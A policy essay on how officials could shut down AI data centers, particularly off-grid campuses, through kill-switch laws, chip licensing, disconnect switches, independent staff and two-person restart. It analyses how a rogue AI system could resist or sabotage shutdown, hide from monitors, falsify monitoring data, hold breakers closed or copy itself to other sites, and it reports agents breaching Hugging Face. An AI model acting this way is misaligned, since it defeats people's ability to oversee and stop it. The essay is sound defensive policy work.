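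But these instructions are meant to keep the grid stable. If the grid is stable, an operator has no obvious reason to order a campus to disconnect because of what an AI system is doing there. A campus can also comply by switching to backup power and continuing to compute, as it can under the Texas law for grid emergencies. A Texas House committee's version of the bill behind that law counted only backup that could serve at least half of the site's demand. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) said it was developing a system to send curtailment instructions to large loads under the same law.

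The standards also don't apply to the sites that worry safety writers most, because NERC's definition covers only computing sites that receive power through equipment connected to the bulk grid. A gas-powered campus that never connects would have no duty to ride through a fault or answer a grid operator's call. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the grid, since such a campus can't disturb it.

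A ride-through rule could hinder an emergency shutdown if it makes no exception for one. Texas forbids covered sites from disconnecting while the grid's voltage and frequency are within set ranges. The rule is meant for sites that trip automatically, and nobody seems to have proposed using it against a company that switches off a dangerous system. Still, a company's lawyers might hesitate over a direct disconnect that could remove a gigawatt of demand from the grid without warning. Explicitly allowing it in the rules would remove the doubt.

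The most useful part of the new standards for emergency shutdown may be the reporting and record-keeping requirements. The August drafts would require data centers to report how they expect to use their computing equipment, with updates at least every 13 months. Owners would also have to record when their main circuit breakers open and close, including those for on-site generation. After a grid cut, investigators could ask for these records to find out whether a site's generators had taken over. They would learn this only afterwards, but they would then know which sites another grid cut could stop.

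## Who would order a shutdown and who would carry it out

At a data center that takes all its power from the public grid, both the operator (the AI company or its landlord) and the utility can cut the power. At a grid-independent site, the decision rests with the operator and perhaps with a firm it pays to run the power plant.

Safety writers can see leaving the grid as the loss of an independent party that could cut the power. A utility is regulated, has no stake in the AI company's success, and loses little by disconnecting one customer. Defenders of on-site power can answer that the operator is closer and can act faster, and that having one fewer party to persuade helps in an emergency.

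That answer works only if the operator is willing to stop. A willing operator doesn't need the utility's consent, though an off-grid site is spared having to warn the grid operator before dropping a gigawatt of demand. If the operator of a grid-connected site refuses, officials can still turn to the utility. Suppose the operator refuses one time in five, and the utility would act in half of those cases. The shutdown then fails 10% of the time at a grid-connected site and 20% of the time at an off-grid one. Backup power narrows the gap, because a site with a day of diesel may keep running for too long after the utility cuts it off.

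When a separate company such as VoltaGrid runs the power plant, a company other than the data center's operator still controls the main supply. But it is a poor substitute for a utility for carrying out a shutdown, because its contract commits it to keeping the power on, the plant may have only one customer, and the data center's staff usually control the diesel generators.

### What the operator would lose

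A gigawatt of computing can earn an AI company about $274 million a day, based on SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate. A utility selling a gigawatt of power at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour would take in about $1.4 million a day. A three-day shutdown over a false alarm could therefore cost the AI company more than $800 million in sales and the utility about $4 million.

The company would also be admitting in public that it had lost control of its product. It has some self-interest in stopping, since lawsuits could destroy a company that kept a dangerous system running. But the harm to the company from stopping is immediate and certain, while the danger may turn out not to be real. The developer also usually knows the most about its model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article, calls this the "epistemic conundrum of AI": the party best placed to judge a system has strong legal, financial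 and reputational interests in keeping it running.

The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence on this, because the runs that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute stopped were tests that earned no revenue. A somewhat costlier case came in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. According to Perez, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet tighter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but kept developing it.

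Being close to the machines gives the operator a clear advantage in preserving the logs that investigators need. A sudden power cut can destroy or corrupt them, as Perez points out, but an operator can save them before opening the breakers if there is time.

### What US officials could do today

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies involved won't act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A judge could compel a reluctant operator to stop, but not quickly. Officials could also try to make network providers disconnect the site, but the paper describes the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested, or both.

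Using electricity law would be no faster. Heatmap explains that its rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer in this kind of emergency, and that nobody wrote them for a facility whose software could act by itself and harm people thousands of miles away. A state regulator might see a customer that pays its bills and draws a steady load, while all the victims live elsewhere.

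This weakens the safety case for keeping data centers on the grid. The utility's independence helps little if the utility has no lawful reason to open the breaker. When a campus leaves the grid, officials mostly lose a shutdown method that a future law could have let them use.

Other countries have the same gap. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and internationally. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems, and none in force covers servers, chips or power supply. (US export controls govern who may acquire chips, not whether they keep running.) The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to use it. Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm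 to people's lives. Because any agency can require one, no single agency is clearly responsible.

### The Texas law on cutting off large customers

Texas has come closest to giving utilities a usable shutoff switch, although for a different purpose. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB6) requires large new customers to accept cuts when a power shortage forces utilities to disconnect people. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, four years after a winter storm caused deadly blackouts. Utilities must install whatever equipment they need to reduce these customers' demand, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* adds that the utility must first confer with the customer, as far as feasible.

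ERCOT must use all its other emergency services, except those that stabilize the grid's frequency, before it can use its separate power to make large customers cut demand or switch to backup, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy summary.

The mandatory cuts don't apply to sites that connected before 2026, to critical industrial customers, or to natural gas facilities. They cover only customers served at transmission voltage, so a campus that never connects to the grid, such as OpenAI's in Shackelford County, is also outside the rule. If Texas classified AI data centers as critical customers, much as the American Security Project wants the federal government to do, they might be exempt too.

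SB6 also applies only when electricity is scarce, so a rogue AI system would not trigger it when the grid has enough power. But the sites it covers will have the shutoff equipment, and Texas legislators could add a second trigger to the law that has utilities cut off a dangerous AI system. The utility would still have to deal with the site's backup power.

### The order that took two models offline

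American officials stopped an AI service in June 2026 without cutting off its electricity. They had learned that Amazon researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the researchers' method.

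So the government can act within hours if it orders the AI company to act and the company obeys, whether or not the company's data centers have their own power plants. But the order to Anthropic only restricted who could use the models and didn't require the company to switch off any computers. It would have been of little use against a company that refused to comply or a system that no longer obeyed its developer.

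The legal basis was also improvised. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would provide some of that framework. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down.

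The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to take any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence first. Covered incidents include:

- an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
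- a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had done so. The department would then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for addressing who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how to stop it. This criticism only partly applies to the bill, which requires a working shutdown capability and a check afterwards.

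But all its measures rely on the AI company. As Perez notes, none covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, so the department couldn't use them to order a landlord, a plant owner or a utility to act. California's SB 1047 has come closest of any American proposal. It would have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

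The bill's thresholds leave further gaps. It covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that a company is still training or uses only internally might not be covered, although a campus with its own power plant may well be running such a model. The mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario would probably fall below the revenue threshold. The developer of its model would probably be covered but can't reach the rogue agent.

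Incidents during structured testing don't count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. CISA could close some of these gaps without a new law because it would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but the testing exception is in a different definition.

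A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 7% of what SemiAnalysis estimates a gigawatt of computing can earn in a day, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to comply if it thought the order was wrong. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which is a stronger threat, and Colgan and colleagues expect a forced shutdown to end up in court anyway.

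In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House.

### Political interference

Some people want data centers off the grid so that governments have less control over them. Travis Fisher, who works on energy policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Tech Companies Need a Hedge Against Worrisome Grid Politics* (2026) that data centers have made enemies in both parties and that a future president may want to cut off their electricity. He proposes private power systems with no physical link to the regulated grid, which would give their customers "freedom from political meddling".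 New Hampshire, Ohio and Utah already allow some form of these systems, and a Senate bill by Tom Cotton would exempt large users from federal electricity regulation.

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that society could slow or interrupt dangerous AI through the regulated grid's utilities, substations and permits. The possibility of such interruption is also why Fisher wants to leave the grid. The forum post warns that data centers can turn to less regulated generation of their own.

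Fisher is mainly worried about anger over electricity bills, and leaving the grid would give a company some protection from a hostile utility regulator. It would give much less protection from a hostile president, because an off-grid campus still needs gas and permits, and its owner still has to obey the courts. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic would have worked equally well if all the company's computers had run on private power.

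That order also shows why people fear that officials would misuse a switch. According to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

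Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. Much of the public might therefore support an official who shut down an unpopular company on weak evidence.

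The Kill Switch Act is clearer about who could order a shutdown than about when. A system that pursues an unintended goal could be anything from an agent attacking hospitals to a chatbot with an odd fixation. The response has to be proportionate, but the secretary is the first to judge whether it is. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but a week offline could cost it about $1.9 billion in sales for each gigawatt.

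Perez suggests limits that would make abuse harder. An emergency order would have to state its reasons, name the activity to stop, and expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also set conditions for restarting, and affected companies would get a prompt review. These limits might also help in a real emergency, because an operator who expects a short shutdown and a fair hearing has less reason to resist. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, Perez's proposal would let officials send orders to the companies that supply the computing.

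### Whether anyone would give the order

People may fail to use an emergency stop even when the danger is visible and they don't need permission. Perez gives the example of a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, which anyone was allowed to press, and he later died.

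His study of AI incidents supports the same conclusion. Two AI models classified 1,213 reported cases of harm, and in 972 of them nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those cases (35%), a means of stopping it existed but nobody used it. In the other 632, something needed to stop it was missing, usually the legal authority. For systems that act on their own, though, the technical means was missing in 30 cases out of 35. This evidence is only loosely relevant to data centers, since most of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it contains few cases in which someone stopped a system before it caused harm.

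If hospitals and agencies depend on a gigawatt campus, an official who shuts it down would get the blame for any resulting harm, while the harm from leaving it on might never happen.

Gruetzemacher argues that the threshold for a drastic response should be roughly the damage that the response itself would do. In a simple version of this rule, an official should order a shutdown when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real and a shutdown would prevent it, H is the harm prevented, and C is the harm the shutdown causes. Suppose a rogue system could do $50 billion of damage and stopping its campus would cost society $5 billion. The official should act if p is above 10%. If hospitals and agencies had good fallbacks and the cost were only $500 million, a 1% chance would be enough.

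In an emergency, the evidence may never get much better than that. Every service that comes to depend on a campus raises C, and so raises the amount of proof an official needs. Gruetzemacher puts the shutdown of a single data center in the mildest of his three classes of response, the one that doesn't seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. That classification will be harder to defend if more essential services rely on one site.

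Preparing society to live through a shutdown lowers C, so Gruetzemacher expects it to make leaders more willing to act. For the most extreme measures, such as cutting power to whole regions, he prioritizes food, medicine and backup power. For the shutdown of one campus, the equivalent would be ensuring that a hospital can work for a week without its AI tools, or that a dispatch center can switch to another supplier.

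Some resilience therefore helps safety, depending on what is made resilient. A fallback at the hospital keeps patients safe when the data center's computers stop, whether because of an attack, a storm or a deliberate order, while a gas plant on the campus keeps those computers running when outsiders cut the power.

A shutdown that does little harm is also easier to order for bad reasons, a drawback Gruetzemacher doesn't dwell on. Better fallbacks therefore make legal limits on the switch more important. He also hopes that a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI system from trying to take control by making success seem less certain. This is speculative, and a system capable of such planning might wait until people depended on it more.

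The Kill Switch Act would require the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the bill wouldn't require hospitals or agencies to keep their own backups.

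## Designs that keep the power on and leave the off switch with people

The fourth position is that a campus should have whatever power supply it needs to outlast an attack, and people should have a separate way to switch off the computers. It relies on the fact that stored fuel delays a shutdown only when people have to stop the site by cutting off its supplies.

Several writers have proposed parts of such a design. Perez wants a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each site where people could halt an AI agent. Congress imposed a similar duty in 1893, when it required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes. Gruetzemacher wants physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass by hacking alone. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes chips that stop running unless somebody keeps renewing their permission. This design has the same weakness as a fuel blockade.

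### The trouble with withholding a supply

Suppose a campus with full tanks can run at full load for F days after fuel deliveries stop. The generators burn the stored fuel at the same rate whether a saboteur blocks the pipeline or officials block it to stop an AI system, so the campus runs for F days in either case. Nobody can shorten the officials' wait without also shortening the time the campus can survive an attack.

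If the supplier takes A days to act on the officials' request, then

run-on time = A + F

The wait will be shorter if the tanks are partly empty and longer if the operator saves fuel by switching off some computers. But if the operator guarantees that the site can always run for at least ten days without deliveries, a fuel blockade cannot stop it sooner.

The same reasoning applies to each supply separately. A campus with a week of stored gas but only an hour of stored cooling water will have to stop about an hour after someone closes the water main. Either officials or a saboteur could use this to shut it down.

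With a direct disconnect, somebody has to do something at the site, so a lack of supplies no longer has to serve as the signal to stop. If it takes D minutes to deliver the order and open the breakers, then

run-on time = D

This formula does not include F, so storing more fuel doesn't slow the shutdown. A direct disconnect is safe only if officials can use it and attackers can't, and a smaller fuel tank would not solve that security problem.

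### Chips that need a license to run

Petrie would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and counts down how many more operations it will allow. If the count reaches zero, the block stops working. To top up the count, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, which might be a regulator or a group of countries. The authorizer sends back a license, a digitally signed message valid only for that number. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

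The chips stop by default because, as Petrie points out, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. That is a good reason when the chips are stolen or smuggled. But the data center then also depends on licenses from outside, which brings back the conflict between protecting it from attack and being able to shut it down in an emergency.

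Suppose a fresh license lasts for a time T, and each renewal, at intervals of R, restores the full T. The longest outage the chip is sure to survive is T − R, because that is how long it can still run if it loses its connection just before a renewal. If officials decide to stop the chip just after a renewal, they may have to wait the full T.

| License length (T) | Renewed every (R) | Sure to survive a lost connection for | May run after a stop decision for |
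|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days |
| 7 days | 10 minutes | 6 days, 23 hours, 50 minutes | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour |

Renewing more often helps the chips survive a longer outage without making the officials wait longer. But the officials' longest possible wait is always at least as long as the outage the chips are sure to survive.

In the earlier example, an AI system needs two days to establish itself elsewhere, and people take three hours to notice the danger and decide to act. A seven-day license could leave the system running for five days too long. A one-hour license would stop it within four hours of the start of its attempt, but a saboteur could also shut down the whole campus by cutting its communications for an hour, however much gas it had. The longest license that would stop the system in time is 45 hours. If it were renewed every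 hour, the chips could run for at least 44 hours without a connection. That looks like a reasonable compromise if the two-day estimate is right, but nobody can know that in advance.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that people have time to restore communications or deliver new licenses by satellite or on a storage device. This favors resilience and suits a government that wants to disable stolen chips eventually, but it is much less useful for stopping a rogue system quickly.

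The blocks count operations, not hours, so a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed could make a seven-day license last 70 days. The published rules for the counter don't include a maximum. If each license adds a fixed amount, an operator who runs the chips slowly for a month could build up a reserve of unused operations, unless the authorizer or the circuit limits the total.

The counter also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A site with a week left on its licenses would lose them all if its racks lost power for a moment, and it couldn't restart until it had a connection. An attack that interrupted both power and communications would therefore be especially damaging at a site without batteries, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta.

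Licensing could also create a weakness shared by every site. If the authorizer's own systems failed, none of the licensed campuses in a country could renew, and with one-hour licenses they would all shut down within an hour.

### A switch between the batteries and the chips

Petrie acknowledges that direct physical control of a data center is the most straightforward way to govern its chips. A gigawatt campus in Texas is easy to find, so officials could rely on a direct disconnect there. The disconnect has to be downstream of the point where all the power sources, including the batteries, join the circuit. Any batteries inside the racks need their own disconnect.

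Opening the breakers by hand could take hours. Suppose that each breaker beyond the batteries feeds 2 megawatts (MW), and that every rack has two separate feeds in case one fails. A gigawatt of computing would then have about 1,000 such breakers, and staff would have to open all of them, because a rack can run on either feed. At a minute per breaker, one person would need almost 17 hours, and ten people 100 minutes. A button wired to all the breakers would open them in under a second, and staff could still open them by hand if the button failed.

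Many computer rooms already have such a button. A US workplace safety rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires controls at a computer room's main exit doors that can disconnect all its electronic equipment, and a similar way to disconnect its dedicated cooling. The California Code of Regulations has the same requirement, under *Disconnecting Means*. The federal rule exempts "integrated electrical systems", a category meant for industrial wiring that needs an orderly shutdown. The owner of a campus with its own power plant might argue that the campus qualifies.

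EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) explains that the emergency power-off button protects firefighters, who could be electrocuted if they sprayed water in a room still powered by batteries elsewhere. Pressing it typically opens the room's breakers. The building trade has therefore already had to find a way to stop computers that keep running on batteries after mains power is cut.

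But owners can often avoid installing the button. The National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, requires it only if the designer uses looser wiring rules for computer rooms. The draft of the 2026 edition keeps this choice, according to *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, by a building official who posts online as jar546. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* tells designers that the buttons are not mandatory for data centers and that IT managers dread them as single points of failure. The federal workplace rule offers no such choice, so designers who follow only the code may be overlooking that rule.

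The existing buttons would also need changes before officials could rely on them to stop an AI system. Each button usually covers only one room, and a campus has many. According to EC&M, pressing the button commonly completes a circuit that trips the breakers. If someone cuts the wire, the button stops working and the computers keep running. Gruetzemacher instead wants shutdown mechanisms to disconnect the system if the mechanism itself is compromised.

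Breakers that stay closed only while they receive a signal would be safer against a rogue AI system, but they would make the site less resilient, because a broken wire could stop a gigawatt of computing. A compromise would be to sound an alarm when the signal fails and give the staff an hour to repair it before the breakers open. Anyone who disabled the shutdown button could then delay the shutdown by at most an hour, and people could still open the breakers by hand during that time.

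### Who holds the switch

If an operator refuses to shut down a data center, an off switch on site helps only if someone else can reach it. Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments could oversee data centers continuously, perhaps with inspectors on site. Giving those inspectors a switch in a locked room, and the authority to use it, would be a further step.

Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about a dozen staff. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year, or about 13 minutes of revenue for a gigawatt campus by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The regulator should probably employ them and charge the operator a fee, because the operator could fire its own employees for shutting down the campus.

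Independent staff with a working off switch could more than make up for the loss of the utility. In the earlier example, a shutdown fails 20% of the time at an off-grid site and 10% of the time at a grid-connected one. If independent staff would act in nine of every ten cases in which the operator refused, the off-grid failure rate would fall to 2%. These figures are only illustrative.

Independent staff still need to receive the shutdown order. An AI system that controlled the campus network might block it, or an enemy might cut the phone lines. A radio or satellite phone that doesn't use the campus network would help. The staff could also have standing instructions to stop the computers after a certain number of hours without contact, but an enemy could then stop the site by jamming its communications. It would be better if the instructions also required the staff to have seen evidence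 of danger at the site.

### Turning the computers back on

Cutting the power leaves an AI system's files on the site's storage, so the system may start running again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting emergency measures before removing the threat leaves everyone facing the same threat again.

Gruetzemacher proposes that restarting should be harder than stopping. People would control a physical shutdown mechanism that hackers could not bypass by cyber means alone, and two people would have to authenticate themselves physically to restart the system. The proposal covers large-scale power generation and distribution in general, and Gruetzemacher offers it as an example for experts to refine. On an AI campus, stopping only the power plant would leave the batteries and diesel generators running, so the mechanism would also have to control the breakers next to the racks.

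With this arrangement, one person can stop the computers, but restarting them takes more than one. That makes sense if losing a few more hours of revenue is less serious than letting a dangerous system resume. The arrangement also prevents an AI system from reversing the shutdown through software, as long as the breakers have no motor that a computer can use to close them. The US federal safety regulation that covers computer rooms already has a similar requirement for elevators. An elevator's main disconnect may open automatically before sprinklers come on, but someone has to close it by hand.

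Before the restart, staff would have to disconnect the site from outside networks and find out which machines the system had used. Gruetzemacher suggests giving data centers a "safe mode", in which the computers could start for diagnosis without resuming normal operation. Staff should also bring the computers back in stages, because suddenly reconnecting a large data center can pull down the grid's frequency and voltage (*From Grid to Chip*, 2026).

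Chip licensing would help here because Petrie's counters start at zero when the chips power on, so cutting power to the racks would also cancel their licenses. Even an operator who forced the breakers closed couldn't run the chips without the authorizer's approval. If licenses lasted a week, a campus could keep running through a six-day communications outage, stop within seconds when someone used the disconnect, and stay off until the authorizer approved a restart.

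### Stopping part of a site, or limiting its fuel

Officials will be more willing to use a switch if it doesn't also shut down a hospital's records system. Designers could put the AI racks on separate circuits from the cooling and essential services. The electrical code already lets a disconnect cover "designated zones" within a room, according to *NEC 645.10*, another post by jar546. The federal rule requires a way to cut the cooling but doesn't require the same button to do it, so the pumps could keep removing heat after an AI shutdown to protect the equipment.

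Interrupting only part of a computing load has precedents. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* reports that Quebec's electric utility can require cryptocurrency miners on a special tariff to cut the power they use for mining to 5% of their recent peak. It must give two hours' notice and can require this for up to 300 hours a year. But the same limit would leave an AI data center that peaks at 1 GW with 50 MW, enough for 500 to 1,000 AI racks, which could keep a trained model running.

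A rogue system may therefore be able to move to the exempt part of a site. To prevent this, that part would need its own network as well as its own circuits, and inspectors would have to check that the operator hadn't labeled ordinary AI work as essential. Separate circuits also don't help if the hospital relies on the suspect model.

Another partial measure is to leave the power on and restrict the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and connections to the outside that are fast enough to send text to users but too slow for a large training run. The slow connections would also delay an AI system trying to copy itself out of the data center. At 10 megabits per second, a system confined to one group would need about nine days to send out a one-terabyte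 model, although a system that controlled many groups could do it faster by sending a piece through each.

Some people would rather limit how long the site can run on backup power. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* raises the possibility of regulating backup power that lets data centers evade emergency orders, and one way to do this would be to cap stored fuel. A cap is a poor substitute for an off switch, because reducing the time officials must wait for the site to run out of fuel equally reduces the length of outage it can survive.

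The cap would also have to be very low. In the two-day example, officials have 45 hours left after they decide to act, and the site could make its fuel last almost ten times as long by reducing its load. To be sure of stopping it in time, regulators would have to limit it to about five hours of stored fuel at full load, including the diesel, which is less than many ordinary data centers keep today. The campus could still run through a blackout as long as its pipeline kept working, but it would fail soon after an attack on both the grid and the pipeline.

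Regulators could instead allow a large fuel store only if the site has a working disconnect. The same forum post suggests that a site might have to prove that a competent authority has checked its shutdown procedures before it gets access to backup generation. Utilities already wait for an inspector's approval before connecting many new buildings. An off-grid campus has no utility connection, so officials would have to attach the condition to the permits for its power plant or fuel tanks.

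### Inspections and timed drills

A disconnect can fail because of a single battery missing from the drawings. Inspectors would have to trace every source of power to the racks, confirm that the breakers open by hand, and look for any computer that can close them again. This could start soon because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, physical inspections of data centers need no new technology.

The inspectors would need training, though. jar546 admits enforcing the emergency-off rule for years on projects that were exempt from it. Some designers argued, but none pointed out the exemption.

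A timed drill would test the people as well as the wiring. An official would order a shutdown without warning, and observers would time how long the meters between the batteries and the racks took to read zero. Unlike the utility's meter, these would show whether the computers had stopped. Some drills should take place without the operator's help, since the independent staff are there to shut the site down when the operator doesn't help.

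Based on SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate, stopping a whole gigawatt campus for an hour would cost about $11 million in sales. If restarting everything took a full day, the operator would lose about 0.3% of a year's revenue. Operators could reduce these losses by testing the shutdown one building at a time during maintenance, but they would occasionally have to stop the entire site to check whether all the breakers opened together.

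### How the designs compare

The table covers a hypothetical campus with its own gas plant that can run without the grid. It shows whether the computers keep running in the cases of grid sabotage and lost communications, and whether people can stop them in the other three cases.

| Design | Status | Grid sabotage | Lost communications | Unwilling operator | Compromised controls | Copies at other sites |
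|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking fuel, one week stored | Possible now | Keeps running | Keeps running | Stops after a week, or later at reduced load | Same, if workers can close the valve by hand | No effect on them |
| Blocking fuel, five hours stored | Proposed | Keeps running while the pipeline works | Keeps running | Stops after five hours, or up to about two days at reduced load | Same | No effect on them |
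| Seven-day chip license, renewed daily | Proposed | Keeps running if the racks never lose power | Runs for at least six days | Stops within a week at full speed | Same, if the security blocks work | Stops licensed chips anywhere, just as slowly |
| One-hour chip license, renewed every ten minutes | Proposed | Keeps running if the racks never lose power | Stops within an hour | Stops within an hour at full speed | Same, if the security blocks work | Stops licensed chips anywhere within an hour at full speed |
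| Emergency-off buttons held by the operator | Exist in some computer rooms | Keeps running | Keeps running | Fails | Works if the staff can also trip the breakers by hand | No effect on them |
| Hand-operated disconnect with independent staff and two-person restart | Parts exist, whole only proposed | Keeps running | Keeps running, but a stop order needs another route | Works | Works | Needs a switch at each site |
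| Disconnect for AI racks only | Zone disconnects exist, use against AI proposed | Keeps running | Keeps running | Works if outsiders hold the switch | May fail if the system can reach the exempt racks | No effect on them |

None of these designs is clearly at the prototype stage. Chip licensing comes closest, because engineers have built compact versions of some of the circuits that Petrie would use. But in 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware restrictions their lowest grade, meaning that not even functional prototypes existed. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and older chips without the circuits would remain in use even longer.

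Other approaches may be faster. Petrie has also proposed a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, that would use security hardware the chips already have but would be easier to defeat by tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years.

For a single known campus, the disconnect with independent staff is the best of these designs. It is the only one that lets the site survive both kinds of attack and lets people shut it down quickly when the operator refuses. It needs no new technology, only money and a law authorizing someone to use it.

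An off switch at one site is much less effective if the AI system has spread to others. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the system is confined to data centers and investigators can find the machines, for instance from their internet addresses. Every site would need a working switch, and people would have to use the switches at about the same time to keep the system from moving between sites. Even then, the harm may continue, since Sienicki and Sienicki note that other people and systems may already have acted on what the AI produced.

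Licensing has an advantage here because it can stop chips that nobody has located. But an authorizer who didn't know which chips held the copies would have to withhold licenses from every chip, including those serving hospitals and the people responding to the emergency. Petrie suggests that future licenses could allow a chip to run only particular models or approved tasks. An authorizer could then block the dangerous model while other models kept running, but this version is even further from being built than the basic one.

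## Whether an off switch can be kept out of an attacker's hands

One objection to any off switch, however well designed, is that an enemy, an angry employee or a blackmailer might get to use it. A campus with its own power plant and a month of fuel could then be easier for an attacker to shut down than an ordinary data center on the grid.

An off switch can fail in two ways. In a missed stop, the computers keep running when somebody should have stopped them. In a false trip, they stop when they should have kept running, because of an accident, sabotage, a forged order or an official's abuse of power. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

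### How many people should have to agree

Suppose that each person with access to the switch independently has a 10% chance of failing to act in a real emergency and a 1% chance each year of wrongly stopping the site. These invented numbers illustrate how the rule for using the switch affects both errors.

| Who must act | Missed stop, per emergency | False trip, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One person, acting alone | 10% | 1% |
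| Either of two people | 1% | About 2% |
| Both of two people | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two people to agree on a shutdown nearly eliminates false trips but almost doubles missed stops. Letting any two of three people trigger a shutdown results in fewer false trips and fewer missed stops than relying on one person. This would require three independent staff on duty instead of two, raising the cost from about $2.4 million a year to $3.6 million.

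The weak point is the assumption that the three people would make mistakes independently. A convincing forged order could fool all of them at once, and an AI system that falsified the site's monitoring data could convince them all that nothing was wrong. The staff should therefore have a way to check an order, such as a one-time code or a call back to a known number. But if they lose the code or the phone line, they may not be able to confirm a real order, and the shutdown may fail.

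### Whether a broken switch should leave the site on or off

The same trade-off arises when part of the switch breaks. A cut wire prevents an emergency shutdown if the breakers stay closed when they lose the signal, and causes an unneeded shutdown if they open.

The severity of the false trip depends on where the break occurs. In the earlier example, a gigawatt campus has about 1,000 breakers beyond the batteries, and each rack has two feeds. If only one breaker loses its signal and opens, the racks it supplies keep running on their other feed. The whole campus stops if the equipment that sends the signal to all 1,000 breakers fails.

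Designers could let each breaker open when its own wire breaks. To protect the shared signal, they could send it from two separate places and have the breakers open only when both signals disappear. A saboteur would then have to disable both transmitters to shut down the campus, but a rogue AI system could hold the breakers closed by keeping only one transmitter running, until staff opened them by hand.

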